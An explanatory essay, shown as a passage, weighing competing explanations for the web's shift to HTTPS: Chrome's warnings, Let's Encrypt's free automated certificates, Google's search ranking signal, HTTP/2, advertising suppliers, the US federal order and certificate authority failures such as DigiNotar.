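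Before making the permission prompt the default, Google tested it on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. Thompson and colleagues report that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile fewer than three. Pogorelec quotes Google's early figures from the full rollout, in which less than 1 percent of desktop users see three or more warnings a week and the rates on mobile are even lower.

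Google achieved this partly by exempting private sites. Without the exemption, web developers and people on company networks would have seen many more warnings. The exemption reduces security only slightly, because an attacker has to be on the same local network to interfere. It also spares site owners warnings that they would find hard to avoid, since CAs can't validate private addresses.

For public sites, Google gave nearly a year's notice and contacted companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many of them used HTTP only for an old address that immediately redirected visitors to an HTTPS one. The "Not secure" label doesn't appear during a quick redirect, so it had never put pressure on these companies. The prompt would appear during these redirects, and Thompson and colleagues expected the companies to move to HTTPS before visitors started seeing it.

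Some critics object to browser makers having this power. OSNews, a technology news site, complained of Chrome's "monopolistic influence" and asked whether a blog that reviews chicken sandwiches needs HTTPS. DeBlasio and colleagues reply that any unencrypted request, whatever the page is about, gives an attacker a chance to inject malicious content. The complaint about Chrome's influence still holds, since a blogger who disagrees with Google has nowhere to appeal.

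Mozilla's engineers stop short of blocking HTTP entirely, since that would make old sites that nobody is going to update inaccessible. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest that browsers might one day allow HTTP for sites created before a fixed date and block it for newer ones. They haven't worked out how a browser could reliably determine a site's age.

### How site owners responded

Google's own research weakens the simplest version of the case. If visitors overlook the "Not secure" label, few will leave, and the owner loses little by ignoring it. But the label can also influence owners directly, because they see it on their own sites and their bosses and customers may complain. Before the first label appeared, Google sent site owners messages through its Search Console service, listing example pages on their sites that would trigger the warning. Search Engine Land's *Google Search Console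 warns of nonsecure collection of passwords* reproduces the message.

The best direct evidence comes from the three months after that label appeared. Google's *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (2017) reports that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms fell by 23 percent. Schechter's country data provide a rough comparison. In the year to October 2017, HTTPS rose from 59 to 73 percent of page loads in the US, from 50 to 66 percent in Brazil and from 31 to 55 percent in Japan. In each country, HTTP's share fell by about a third, or about 10 percent every three months. The share of visits going to the pages Chrome had labeled fell about twice as fast.

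Browser pressure should produce a fall like this, although a few big sites could account for much of it. Site owners could also avoid the label without encrypting the whole site, by moving the login form to a separate HTTPS page.

The similar rate of decline in three very different countries suggests that much of the cause was international. Chrome's warnings and free certificates were both international, so either could have contributed.

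Another test is whether sites moved faster when the pressure rose. Google tracked how many of 100 popular sites used HTTPS by default. The counts below come from its announcements and from the study by Felt and colleagues.

| Date | Sites using HTTPS by default | Average gain per month since the previous count | What Chrome had just done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 24 | – | Nothing beyond the 2014 proposal |
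| September 2016 | 37 | 1.9 | Announced the first label |
| February 2017 | 44 | 1.4 | Introduced the first label |
| October 2017 | 71 | 3.4 | Extended it to pages where users type |
| February 2018 | 81 | 2.5 | Announced the label for all HTTP pages |
| July 2018 | 83 | 0.4 | Introduced the label for all HTTP pages |

The fastest growth came in the months after the first label, which fits the case for browser pressure. But the label was not the only pressure on these 100 sites, because Google was also publishing their status by name and offering guidance on how to move. Some operators had probably begun the work long before the label appeared. And the gains almost stopped in early 2018, even though operators of the remaining sites knew that every unencrypted page would be labeled in five months. Those sites may have been the hardest to convert, but the coming label did little to speed up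 the work.

News sites offer a better comparison, because most of their pages don't ask for a password. The January 2017 label did not affect those pages, but the two later steps did. Meisenzahl and Tilton, in *The Uncertain Effects of HTTPS Adoption on Access to Information Worldwide*, tested about 2,000 sites in June 2017 and again in June 2018, a month before Chrome labelled all HTTP pages. The share of news sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 57 percent. Their figures imply that the share among the other sites rose from about 43 to 59 percent. News sites therefore gained about twice as many percentage points in the year when Chrome's plans began to affect them.

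Other possible reasons are that news sites had more room to grow and that a campaign called Secure the News was pressing them to switch. Several large sites held out despite the campaign, and Fox News, the Los Angeles Times and Time all carried the label on the day it arrived.

The evidence is weaker for smaller sites. Meisenzahl and Tilton cite security researcher Scott Helme's scans of the top million sites, in which the share redirecting visitors to HTTPS rose from 31 percent in August 2017 to 38 percent in February 2018. Growth was slower than in previous years, even though Chrome had extended its label midway through the period. The warning also treats all sites alike, so it can't explain the large differences between hosting companies. Mirian and colleagues found HTTPS on 81 percent of the less popular sites that used Cloudflare, which turns it on automatically, compared with 45 percent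 of less popular sites overall. Many of Cloudflare's customers may never have made a decision about HTTPS that a warning could have influenced.

HTTPS had also grown before any label appeared. In November 2016, two months before the first one, Google (2016) reported that HTTPS already accounted for more than half of the pages that desktop users loaded and two-thirds of the time they spent. Some sites may have switched in anticipation of the label, but only if the people running them knew it was coming. Engineers at large companies read the mailing lists where Palmer posted the proposal, but the volunteer who runs a hiking club's website almost certainly didn't. Gmail, Twitter and Facebook had switched before the proposal was posted.

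The 2026 prompt may be a cleaner test of browser pressure than any of the earlier steps. HTTPS use in Chrome had barely grown since about 2020, although certificates were free throughout and Chrome labelled every HTTP page. If public HTTP traffic fell sharply after Google announced the prompt in October 2025, the most likely causes would be the announcement and Google's direct contact with companies. Google's early figures don't show whether it did, because they count the warnings users see, and Chrome shows fewer warnings when people keep returning to the same HTTP sites. A count of the sites that switched to HTTPS between the announcement and the rollout would be much more informative.

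## The case that free, automatic certificates did it

Browser warnings make HTTP less attractive, but they don't make HTTPS cheaper or easier to set up. The founders of Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit certificate authority, thought cost and difficulty were keeping websites from using encryption. In the *2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which runs Let's Encrypt, co-founder Eric Rescorla says people will turn on encryption only if it is "cheap and easy". He argues that the certificates it requires must therefore be cheap and easy to get, and ideally free, after which people "don't really have any excuse not to encrypt".

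Critics of the certificate system commonly complained that it was too difficult for site operators and that it wasn't secure. Aas and colleagues, who include most of the founders, say they focused on the difficulty because they thought it did more to keep HTTPS use low.

### What a certificate cost in 2015

The five largest CAs charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name, but prices varied widely. GoDaddy charged $69 and Symantec $399, although browsers treated the two certificates identically. A wildcard certificate, which covers all of a domain's subdomains, averaged $766. Symantec also charged an extra $597 a year for a certificate that used newer, elliptic-curve cryptography. CAs bundled certificates with warranties and security scans, which made prices hard to compare.

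To get a certificate, an administrator had to choose a certificate authority (CA), generate a key pair, send the CA a signing request, prove control of the domain, pay, and wait, sometimes for days. Installing the certificate often took another hour or more, and many people did it by copying commands they didn't understand from a tutorial. They had to repeat the whole process when the certificate expired, usually after a year or two.

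Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which administrators had set up only 45 percent of certificates correctly. About 13 percent were set up so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site. Owners let about a fifth of certificates expire before renewing them.

A shared hosting company, which keeps many customers' sites on one server, faced these costs for every customer. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* also lists the cost of training staff and the risk that a forgotten renewal takes a customer's site offline. A hosting company could also have a reason to leave HTTPS out of its cheaper packages, because it could sell HTTPS as a feature of the more expensive ones.

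### How ACME does the work

Let's Encrypt replaced all this with an exchange between two programs. The protocol they use is called ACME, for Automatic Certificate Management Environment. If library.example wants a certificate, the exchange goes like this:

1. **Account.** The library's server runs a program called an ACME client, which generates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the CA. The client signs its later requests with the private key, so it needs no password.
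2. **Order.** The client sends the CA the list of domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. **Challenge.** The CA sends back a random value. The client places it in a file at a set address on library.example, or in the domain's DNS record.
4. **Check.** The client reports that the value is in place, and the CA looks it up.
5. **Issuance.** The client sends a signing request with the site's public key, and the CA returns a signed certificate.
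6. **Renewal.** ACME has no separate procedure for this. The client orders a new certificate before the old one expires.

ACME also allows a third kind of challenge, which the server answers during a TLS handshake, but few clients use it. Over 90 days in 2019, clients completed 266 million challenges, 86 percent of them with a file and 13 percent through DNS. Let's Encrypt requires the DNS challenge for wildcard certificates, because a file on one site doesn't show that the applicant controls every subdomain.

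A certificate is no use until somebody installs it. Certbot, the client that EFF maintains, also edits the server's settings, runs checks and reverses the changes if a check fails.

Automatic checks can have flaws that an applicant could exploit. In early 2018, the security researcher Franz Rosén found one in an earlier type of challenge. Its designers had assumed that hosting companies stopped customers from uploading certificates for names they didn't own. Many didn't, so one customer might have obtained a certificate for another customer's site. Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge immediately and eventually replaced it.

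### Why free certificates had to be automatic

Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff in May 2019. Between June 2017 and January 2019, the total number of certificates it had issued grew from 100 million to 538 million, at a cost of about one cent per certificate. If an employee had spent five minutes on each of the 438 million certificates issued in that period, Let's Encrypt would have needed roughly 13,000 full-time staff.

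Automation also works better when certificates are free. If a certificate costs even a few dollars, somebody has to arrange payment, and renewal fails when the credit card expires. A hosting company would have to bill each customer or absorb the cost. Aas and colleagues think most of the large hosting companies would have found it difficult or impossible to provide certificates for their customers' sites if they had to pay for each one.

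Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, while other CAs sold certificates for a year or more. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to push site owners towards automation but long enough for them to renew by hand if they had to. Few people want to install a certificate by hand four times a year. Short lifetimes also limit the damage from a stolen private key, since some browsers don't check whether a CA has revoked a certificate.

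Automatic renewal seems to have worked. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) followed certificates through Let's Encrypt's first year and estimated that more than 70 percent of domain names would still have one after a full year. Most of the names that lost their certificates did so early, which suggests that automatic renewal usually kept working once it was set up properly. Among popular sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, 2.2 percent had let them expire by 2019, compared with 3.9 percent of all HTTPS sites.

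### How a new CA became trusted

A new CA can apply to the root programmes, but even after it is accepted, browsers and phones already in use don't have its root certificate. It can take years for most Android devices to receive an update that includes it. ISRG first tried to buy an existing root, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million. It made a few offers but didn't complete a purchase.

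In October 2014 ISRG reached an agreement with IdenTrust, a CA that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust used its root to sign the certificate for Let's Encrypt's own signing key, which is called cross-signing. A browser checking library.example's certificate could therefore follow the signatures up to a root it already had. IdenTrust also provided data centres that met the auditors' standards. ISRG (2025) says Let's Encrypt could not have launched without IdenTrust. By August 2018, all the major root programmes had accepted ISRG's own root.

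With cross-signing, visitors didn't have to install or update anything. DANE, an earlier proposal from 2012, would have let site owners vouch for their keys through DNS without relying on a CA. But it was useless to site owners until browsers supported it, and browser makers had little reason to add support while no sites used it. According to Aas and colleagues, no major browser ever added it.

The first money came from large donations that Akamai, Cisco, EFF and Mozilla committed in late 2014. It paid for equipment, hosting and the first staff. In 2018, corporate sponsors provided 83 percent of ISRG's funding and individuals 3 percent. By the first ten months of 2025, sponsorship had fallen to 40 percent of income, and most of the rest came from grants and other contributions. ISRG has also received €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, to prepare Let's Encrypt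 for quantum computers.

Browser pressure and free certificates are harder to treat as competing explanations because Mozilla contributed to both. Its employees helped to found Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, and Mozilla then restricted new Firefox features to sites using HTTPS.

### Hosting companies decided for their customers

Someone who builds a website for a hair salon on Wix or Squarespace never touches the server and may not know what a certificate is. The hosting company can add HTTPS without asking them. By 2019, about 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services.

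By January of that year, Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for 223 million names. About half of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates got them through a plugin for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies install on their servers. Unified Layer, part of the group that owns the hosting brands Bluehost and HostGator, ran nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27 percent of all the publicly reachable names that Let's Encrypt covered.

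The pattern had appeared in the first year. Aertsen and colleagues took a year of certificates from the Certificate Transparency logs and used DNS records to identify the company hosting each domain. By September 2016, WordPress.com hosted 22 percent of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates, the French company OVH 19 percent and Shopify 6 percent. All three had announced that they were getting certificates for their customers.

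About 98 percent of the domains were outside the million most popular sites. Among those at hosting companies, more than 90 percent were on shared servers, where prices and profit margins are lowest and encryption had seemed least likely to spread. Most of the sites also existed before they got HTTPS. In the Netherlands, where the researchers had registration dates, the typical domain was more than two years old when it got its first Let's Encrypt certificate.

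The dates help separate this from browser pressure. These companies had acted by the time Google announced Chrome's first "Not secure" label in September 2016. They may have known about Google's 2014 proposal, but their customers' visitors had not yet seen a warning.

Still, Amazon, OVH and the German company Hetzner also rent servers to people who set up HTTPS themselves, so a large hosting company's share doesn't show that it made the decision. Aas and colleagues calculate that the largest companies to issue certificates for all their customers accounted for 34 percent of Let's Encrypt names. The owners of those tens of millions of sites probably never weighed the costs and benefits, but plenty of other owners did.

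Another obstacle to encrypting sites on shared servers was disappearing at about the same time. When many sites share one internet address, the server has to know which site the visitor wants before it can send the right certificate. Browsers include the site's name in their first message, but Internet Explorer on Windows XP never did. Microsoft stopped supporting XP in April 2014, and as people replaced it, hosting companies had less reason to worry about shutting visitors out. Some of the growth on shared servers might therefore have come a few years later even without Let's Encrypt, although somebody would still have had to pay for the certificates.

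### Many sites, few page loads

Let's Encrypt had issued most of the certificates valid in 2019, but its certificates secured only 3.6 percent of full handshakes in Firefox Beta, the test version of Firefox. (A browser performs a full handshake when it first connects to a server, and can often shorten later ones.) DigiCert and GlobalSign, whose root certificates the ten most popular sites relied on, authenticated most connections.

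Let's Encrypt's share of handshakes may understate its share of page loads, because loading one news article can involve dozens of handshakes with advertising and analytics companies. But even if its share of encrypted page loads had been five times its share of handshakes, more than 80 percent of those page loads would have depended on other CAs, so Let's Encrypt can't directly explain most of the rise in Chrome's HTTPS share between 2015 and 2019.

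Let's Encrypt had little direct effect on the biggest sites. Until mid-2019, none of the top 100 used one of its certificates. Over 83 percent of those sites had certificates that involved checks on the organisation running the site, which Let's Encrypt doesn't offer.

Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. The monthly averages below come from their counts.

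| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Average fall per month | Sites using Let's Encrypt | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 56,280 | – | 330 | – |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 600 | 8,199 | 610 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 1,670 | 18,326 | 920 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 810 | 30,229 | 990 |

Let's Encrypt was available throughout 2016, but these sites moved to HTTPS slowly until Chrome introduced its first label in January 2017. The monthly rate at which they moved then nearly tripled, while Let's Encrypt's growth rose by only half. Something other than free certificates must have changed in 2017, and Chrome's label is an obvious candidate. The tools for using Let's Encrypt were also improving, but that can't explain why sites that bought certificates elsewhere moved.

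Many of the popular sites that chose Let's Encrypt weren't new to HTTPS either. In a separate count of long-popular sites, Aas and colleagues found that 75 percent of those using Let's Encrypt had used another CA before. If the same was true of the sites in the table, Let's Encrypt brought HTTPS to about 7,500 of them, while the number of sites without HTTPS fell by almost 36,000.

These figures don't capture the indirect effects of free certificates. A browser maker can more easily justify a warning if any site owner can remove it for free. If Chrome had labelled every HTTP page when the usual fix cost $178 and took an afternoon, small site owners would have complained much more loudly and with better reason. Free certificates may have contributed to the rise in encrypted page loads by making it acceptable for browser makers to put pressure on site owners.

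### Free certificates before Let's Encrypt

StartCom, another CA, began offering free certificates in 2011, but websites were still slow to adopt HTTPS. This counts against the idea that price was the main obstacle.

StartCom's free offer covered only non-commercial sites. StartCom also charged to revoke a certificate, so when a software bug called Heartbleed exposed many servers' private keys in 2014, owners had to pay to cancel certificates they had got for free. The biggest drawback was that customers still had to do most of the work themselves.

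The invented hiking club from earlier valued HTTPS at $60 a year. Even with a free certificate from StartCom, HTTPS would have taken $80 worth of a volunteer's time, more than it was worth to the club. Automation removed most of that $80 in time.

*How Let's Encrypt Changed Everything*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk by a former chief technology officer of the certificate authority GlobalSign, calls the idea that Let's Encrypt won by being free "dead wrong". By 2015, resellers were selling certificates for $3 to $5, far below the average list price. GlobalSign had offered an automated system since 2011, and Cloudflare used it to give its customers free HTTPS.

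The blogger, who advised Let's Encrypt in its early days and later set up Google's CA, argues that the older CAs failed because of their incentives. Each had its own system for automatic requests, which tied customers to that CA, and none had much to gain from a common standard. Because ACME is open, a hosting company can write its software once and change CAs by editing a setting.

He is right that cheap certificates and automation both existed before Let's Encrypt, but price mattered to the companies deciding for millions of sites. At $3 a name, certificates for Unified Layer's 34 million sites would have cost about $100 million a year before any discount. Cloudflare's customers got HTTPS without paying or doing anything, so their case supports the argument for free, automatic certificates rather than counting against it.

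StartCom's experience alone can't settle the question, because its offer of free certificates began before the Snowden disclosures, Google's ranking boost and Chrome's labels, when site owners had fewer reasons to want HTTPS, even for free. The evidence from hosting companies is stronger because it shows sites getting HTTPS in bulk when someone else took over the cost and the work.

### From 90 days to 47

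Let's Encrypt went from serving 492 million websites to 762 million in one year, according to its 2025 report, and it issues ten million certificates on some days. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL certificate authority* puts its share at 60.5 percent of all websites. ISRG attributes Let's Encrypt's current growth to the growth of the web as a whole. That can hardly explain a rise of more than half in one year, so some of the new sites probably came from other certificate authorities. The figures are no longer a good measure of the spread of HTTPS, because its share of page loads has been fairly flat for years.

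The rest of the industry is now adopting short-lived certificates. The first version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. The Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the limit from 39 months to 825 days, and a later change cut it to 398. In *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 CAs and all four browser makers that took part voted to reduce it to 47 days. Five CAs abstained and none voted against. The limit falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47-Day Certificate Era*, 2025).

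The Forum's main reason is that a certificate records what was true on the day the CA issued it. Domains change hands and keys leak, so an old certificate is more likely to be wrong. CAs can revoke certificates, but browsers' checks for revocation are slow and unreliable. Browsers enforce expiry dates almost perfectly. The Forum describes better automation as a side benefit, but owners will have little choice about automating. Under the 47-day limit, anyone who renews by hand will have to do it at least eight times a year, which would cost the hiking club $640 at two hours each time.

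Let's Encrypt will move first, cutting its default certificate lifetime to 64 days from 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in February 2028 (*64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026). Site owners can already choose certificates that last six days. Shorter lifetimes can cause even automatic renewal to fail. A script that renews every 60 days works with a 90-day certificate but would leave a site with an expired 45-day certificate for about two weeks.

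Let's Encrypt advises owners to renew a certificate after about two-thirds of its lifetime, or to use software that gets the renewal time from the CA. It developed the second method after a mistake in January 2022 forced it to revoke about two million certificates. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* also describes a planned DNS challenge that an owner sets up once, so that the renewal software no longer needs permission to change the domain's records.

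Automation also makes it easier to replace certificates in an emergency. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency called for national security systems to move immediately to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Its statement, quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), cites recent discoveries by leading AI companies that affect the security of some systems in use. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) reports that EFF is preparing Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains. Many of their owners may need only a software update, while people who install certificates by hand will have to replace any that depend on the P-256 CA keys Chrome is about to distrust.

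## The case that search ranking, speed and government orders did it

A site owner who has never seen a browser warning and could easily afford a certificate might still adopt HTTPS because it brings more visitors from Google, makes the site faster, or is required by a government. Google's ranking boost is the easiest of these causes to test, because Google announced it more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened and more than two years before Chrome's first label. If the boost had a large effect of its own, many sites should have been moving to HTTPS by 2015.

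### A very lightweight signal

Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (7 August 2014) announced that the company had begun using HTTPS as a factor in ranking search results. Google called it "a very lightweight signal" that affected fewer than 1 percent of searches worldwide and counted for less than the quality of a page's content. It said it might strengthen the signal after giving site owners time to switch.

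Google's later statements suggest that HTTPS had little effect on ranking. In 2015 Gary Illyes, who often speaks for the company on search, described HTTPS as a possible tiebreaker between two otherwise equal results and said it was "perfectly fine" not to use it, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Gary Illyes*. Two years later he said Google had reconsidered strengthening the signal and decided against it (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: No Plans To Boost HTTPS Ranking Factor* (2017)). In its current guidance, Google says it uses Core Web Vitals, a set of measures of how quickly and smoothly pages load, but that other aspects of "page experience", including secure pages, don't directly help a site rank higher. Nearly all public sites now use HTTPS, so a tiebreaker based on it would rarely separate two results.

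Illyes explained in 2016 that, for the ranking boost, Google checked only whether a page's address began with "https". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google HTTPS Boost Still Goes To Insecure Pages* (2016) reported that a page with a broken certificate got the boost too.

### Looking for the boost in search results

Companies that sell search marketing tools looked for the effect within weeks. One of them, seoClarity, tracked 50,000 searches and 218,000 domains from 10 August to 21 September 2014. Pages that moved to HTTPS fell slightly in the rankings, but by much less than results normally shift from week to week, according to Perficient's *How Strong is HTTPS as a Ranking Factor?* (2014). Search Engine Land's *HTTPS URLs Have No Discernible Ranking Benefit In Google Currently* (2014) reports that Searchmetrics, a rival company, found no relationship between HTTPS and rank. The article's writer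 had also just moved two sites to HTTPS. Their traffic from Google fell by 0.6 and 3 percent, and he thought neither drop was meaningful.

These tests rule out a big boost but not the small one Google described. A signal that affects fewer than 1 percent of searches would have affected fewer than about 500 of seoClarity's 50,000 searches. Only 630 of the sites had switched, so few of those 500 searches would have included a site that had switched.

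Comparing HTTPS pages' share of top results with their share of the whole web can mislead in the opposite direction. Search Engine Land's *Google: More First Page URLs In Search Results Are HTTPS* reports that Illyes said HTTPS addresses made up 10 percent of those Google knew about but 30 percent of first-page results. Well-known sites were more likely both to rank highly and to use HTTPS, so a gap would have existed without any boost.

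### Why owners might respond to a boost they can't see

Google keeps most of its ranking method secret, so people who improve sites' rankings for a living pay attention when it confirms even a minor signal.

They also compete with each other. If two camping shops tie for a popular search, the one listed first might earn $2,000 a month from it and the other $1,000. While both use HTTP, each comes first half the time and averages $1,500. If one switches to HTTPS, it wins every tie and earns $2,000, while its rival earns $1,000 until it switches too. Each shop is $500 a month better off with HTTPS, whatever the other does. Once both have switched, each averages $1,500 again, but either would lose $500 a month by going back to HTTP. Even the $258 a year that HTTPS would have cost the hiking club is less than one month's gain. A shop with no close rivals gains nothing by switching, but its owner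 may not know that.

Other companies had an interest in making the signal sound important. In *Google Now Factoring HTTPS Support Into Ranking*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, told anyone who cared about search to make HTTPS a top priority, and recommended a paid Cloudflare account as "a quick way to boost your Google ranking". The signal gave Cloudflare a sales pitch, but it did not prompt the company's plan to offer HTTPS to all its customers for free, which was already close to launch. The message also reached librarians, who had nothing to sell. Askey and Arlitsch (2014) urged them to take notice, warning that libraries had sometimes become harder to find online by ignoring similar announcements.

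Few owners acted quickly. During seoClarity's six-week study, 630 sites switched, or 0.3 percent of the total. Six weeks is a short time to move a large site, but adoption was still low in April 2016, twenty months after the announcement. Felt and colleagues found that 30 percent of about a million sites offered HTTPS that month and only 5 percent sent visitors to it by default. Some of those sites had used HTTPS for years. An employee of the marketing software company SEMrush, writing in Search Engine Journal's *Moving to HTTPS*, also found that most sites weren't moving despite the promised benefit.

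Felt and colleagues, four of whom worked at Google, say only that the ranking signal encourages sites to adopt HTTPS "in theory". They attribute the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. Kerschbaumer and colleagues write only that search engines "presumably" had a positive effect.

The technology news site CNET is the best example of the ranking signal working. John Sherwood, a CNET engineering executive, described the move at a Google conference that Justia (2017) covered. CNET had used HTTPS only where it needed extra security, and it began discussing a full move in late 2014 because of the ranking announcement. By early 2015 it had put the project on hold because its advertising, video and content delivery suppliers couldn't yet support HTTPS. CNET resolved those problems at the end of 2015 and finished the move in October 2016.

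For some site owners, search was a reason not to move to HTTPS. The move changes the address of every page, and a site that makes a mistake can lose much of its traffic from Google. In late 2016, *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (Felt and Schechter, 2016) reassured owners that a careful move would have a negligible effect on their ranking, but it did not promise them a better one.

### A faster protocol for encrypted sites

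HTTP/2, which became a standard in May 2015, gave owners a different reason to switch. With the previous version, a browser generally has to wait for one file to finish before it gets the next over the same connection, so it opens several connections at once. HTTP/2 lets many files travel over one connection at the same time. This can help a page made of dozens of images and scripts, though it makes little difference to a page of plain text.

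The HTTP/2 standard allows unencrypted connections, but Chrome supported the protocol only over HTTPS, as *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* notes, and the other major browsers did the same. This was partly for practical reasons. Proxies and other equipment between the browser and the server often inspect unencrypted web traffic, and some of these devices break connections that use an unfamiliar format. Encryption hides the format from them, and the browser and server can agree to use HTTP/2 during the TLS handshake, without a separate exchange. Browser makers also wanted more of the web to use HTTPS, and they could offer a faster protocol in return.

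The hotel search site trivago tested how HTTPS affected its speed. Justia reports that HTTPS alone made no major difference in the UK and Germany. In Australia, trivago also kept connections open between requests, and its response time fell by 800 milliseconds. Sites can do this over ordinary HTTP too, so that gain can't be credited to encryption. When trivago later added HTTP/2, the average number of connections to its servers dropped considerably while page loads rose. Neither result measures how much sooner a visitor saw a finished page.

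There is less evidence that speed persuaded owners to switch. CNET listed HTTP/2 among its reasons. Trivago switched because it wanted its site to work on unreliable connections. That required service workers, a feature that browsers reserve for HTTPS. Felt and colleagues mention service workers and public demand, but not HTTP/2, when they explain the growth among top sites.

If speed had been a strong motive, sites with complicated pages should have been among the first to move. News sites have some of the most complicated pages on the web. The Washington Post's home page made 262 requests to 41 different origins, which are roughly separate servers. Yet in June 2017, two years after HTTP/2 became a standard, news sites were well behind other sites, according to Meisenzahl and Tilton's figures. Many of the Post's requests went to outside companies, including advertisers, whose servers a news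 site couldn't speed up or encrypt itself.

### Server load and lost advertising

Facebook's experience suggested that servers could handle encryption, though website owners had worried for years that it would overload them. *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017) quotes the company as saying that it handled all its HTTPS traffic with software on "commodity hardware", meaning ordinary servers rather than special encryption equipment.

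The delay in setting up a connection was harder to dismiss. In 2010, Google engineers proposed a browser change that removed one round trip from the handshake. It cut the delay by 30 percent in tests, but Google abandoned it in 2012 because some servers didn't work with it.

The bigger problem for publishers was that they risked losing adverts from suppliers that didn't yet support HTTPS. Those suppliers had little reason to hurry while most publishers still used HTTP. CIO's *It's time to turn on HTTPS* says this kept many sites from switching.

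Google could help break the deadlock because it ran some of the largest advertising networks. In April 2015 it said that it would encrypt the vast majority of the display adverts it served by the end of June. A month before that announcement, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, had called on the whole industry to move to encryption. Other suppliers took longer. *WhoTracks .Me* (2018), a study of the outside companies whose content appears on web pages, found that the share of sites loading all such content over HTTPS rose from 57 to 81 percent in about a year, with news sites still behind.

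Felt and Schechter and Justia report what four large companies found when they moved:

| Site | Traffic or ranking from Google | Speed | Advertising income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayfair (online shop) | No meaningful change | – | – |
| CNET | No change a month after the move; an increase by May 2017 | Improved | Higher advert prices |
| Washington Post | – | – | No material change on Google's advert exchange |
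| trivago | Slight increase | No major change from HTTPS alone | – |

Google picked these companies for its blog and its conference, and it was unlikely to invite a publisher whose income had collapsed. The Washington Post's result also covers only adverts sold through Google, all of which supported HTTPS. Adverts that a publisher sold directly might still need work. As a precaution, the Guardian moved one small section of its site first and fixed the problems it found before continuing.

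### The US federal order

On 8 June 2015, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum known as the HTTPS-Only Standard. It required all federal government websites to offer their services only over HTTPS by the end of 2016, even if the agency running a site saw no benefit in encrypting it.

Felt and colleagues don't report a separate figure for government sites from their February 2017 scan. They write that federal technologists "are moving" sites to HTTPS en masse, which suggests the work was still going on after the deadline.

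Even perfect compliance with the order would have had little direct effect on the web as a whole. The 100 popular sites that Google tracked included only one US government site, that of the National Institutes of Health. Between early 2016 and July 2018, the number of sites on the list that used HTTPS by default grew by 59, and the order can account for at most one of them.

The memorandum might have influenced others indirectly. Companies that supplied web services to federal agencies had to support HTTPS for them and could then offer it to other customers. The memorandum may also have made HTTPS look like ordinary good practice. Both effects are plausible, but the dates offer little support for them. Wikipedia, Reddit and Microsoft's search engine Bing all announced or made the move to HTTPS by default in the same month as the memorandum. Wikipedia's announcement came four days after it,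 following about two years of preparation, and Reddit had offered HTTPS as an option since September 2014. *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* describes the federal standard as a reaction to the growing push for HTTPS, so the memorandum may have been more a result of that push than a cause of it.

### How the evidence compares

The best-supported explanation here is that advertising and other outside suppliers became ready for HTTPS. CNET wanted to switch but had to wait for its suppliers, and it went ahead once they were ready. Data from *WhoTracks .Me* show the same obstacle shrinking across many sites. This explains when publishers could switch better than why they wanted to, and it hardly applies to sites without adverts, such as a hiking club's.

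Search ranking has the next strongest case. CNET's account shows that the ranking signal could prompt a large company to start a project, but the response in the first six weeks was tiny and most sites still lacked HTTPS twenty months later. The case for HTTP/2 is weaker. It offered a technical advantage, but CNET listed it as only one of several reasons, and news sites that seemed to have plenty to gain were slow to switch. The federal order has the least evidence of any effect beyond the sites it covered.

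## The case that certificate authority failures and their policing did it

Warnings, free certificates and search ranking may persuade a site owner to get a certificate, but they don't make the certificate trustworthy. A browser normally accepts a certificate for any domain from any certificate authority (CA) in its root store. So Gmail users depend on CAs that Google has never dealt with, and one careless CA can put every HTTPS site at risk.

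The argument for policing begins with the point that a browser maker has little reason to steer people away from HTTP if an impostor can easily get a certificate for someone else's site. A series of public failures by certificate authorities (CAs) gave browser makers a reason to supervise CAs strictly and the authority to do so when CAs objected. On this view, HTTPS could become the default only because certificates had become reliable enough.

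### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a small Dutch CA whose customers included the Dutch government. In summer 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, for names including google.com, skype.com and the CIA's website. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but didn't tell the browser makers.

DigiNotar missed a fraudulent certificate for google.com, which somebody was using to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. Other browsers accepted it, but Chrome rejected it because Google had built in a short list of CAs allowed to issue certificates for its own domains. In late August an Iranian user asked about Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. Within days, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft announced that they would stop trusting DigiNotar, seven weeks after the intruder issued the certificate.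 Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found signs that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the certificate, almost all of them in Iran.

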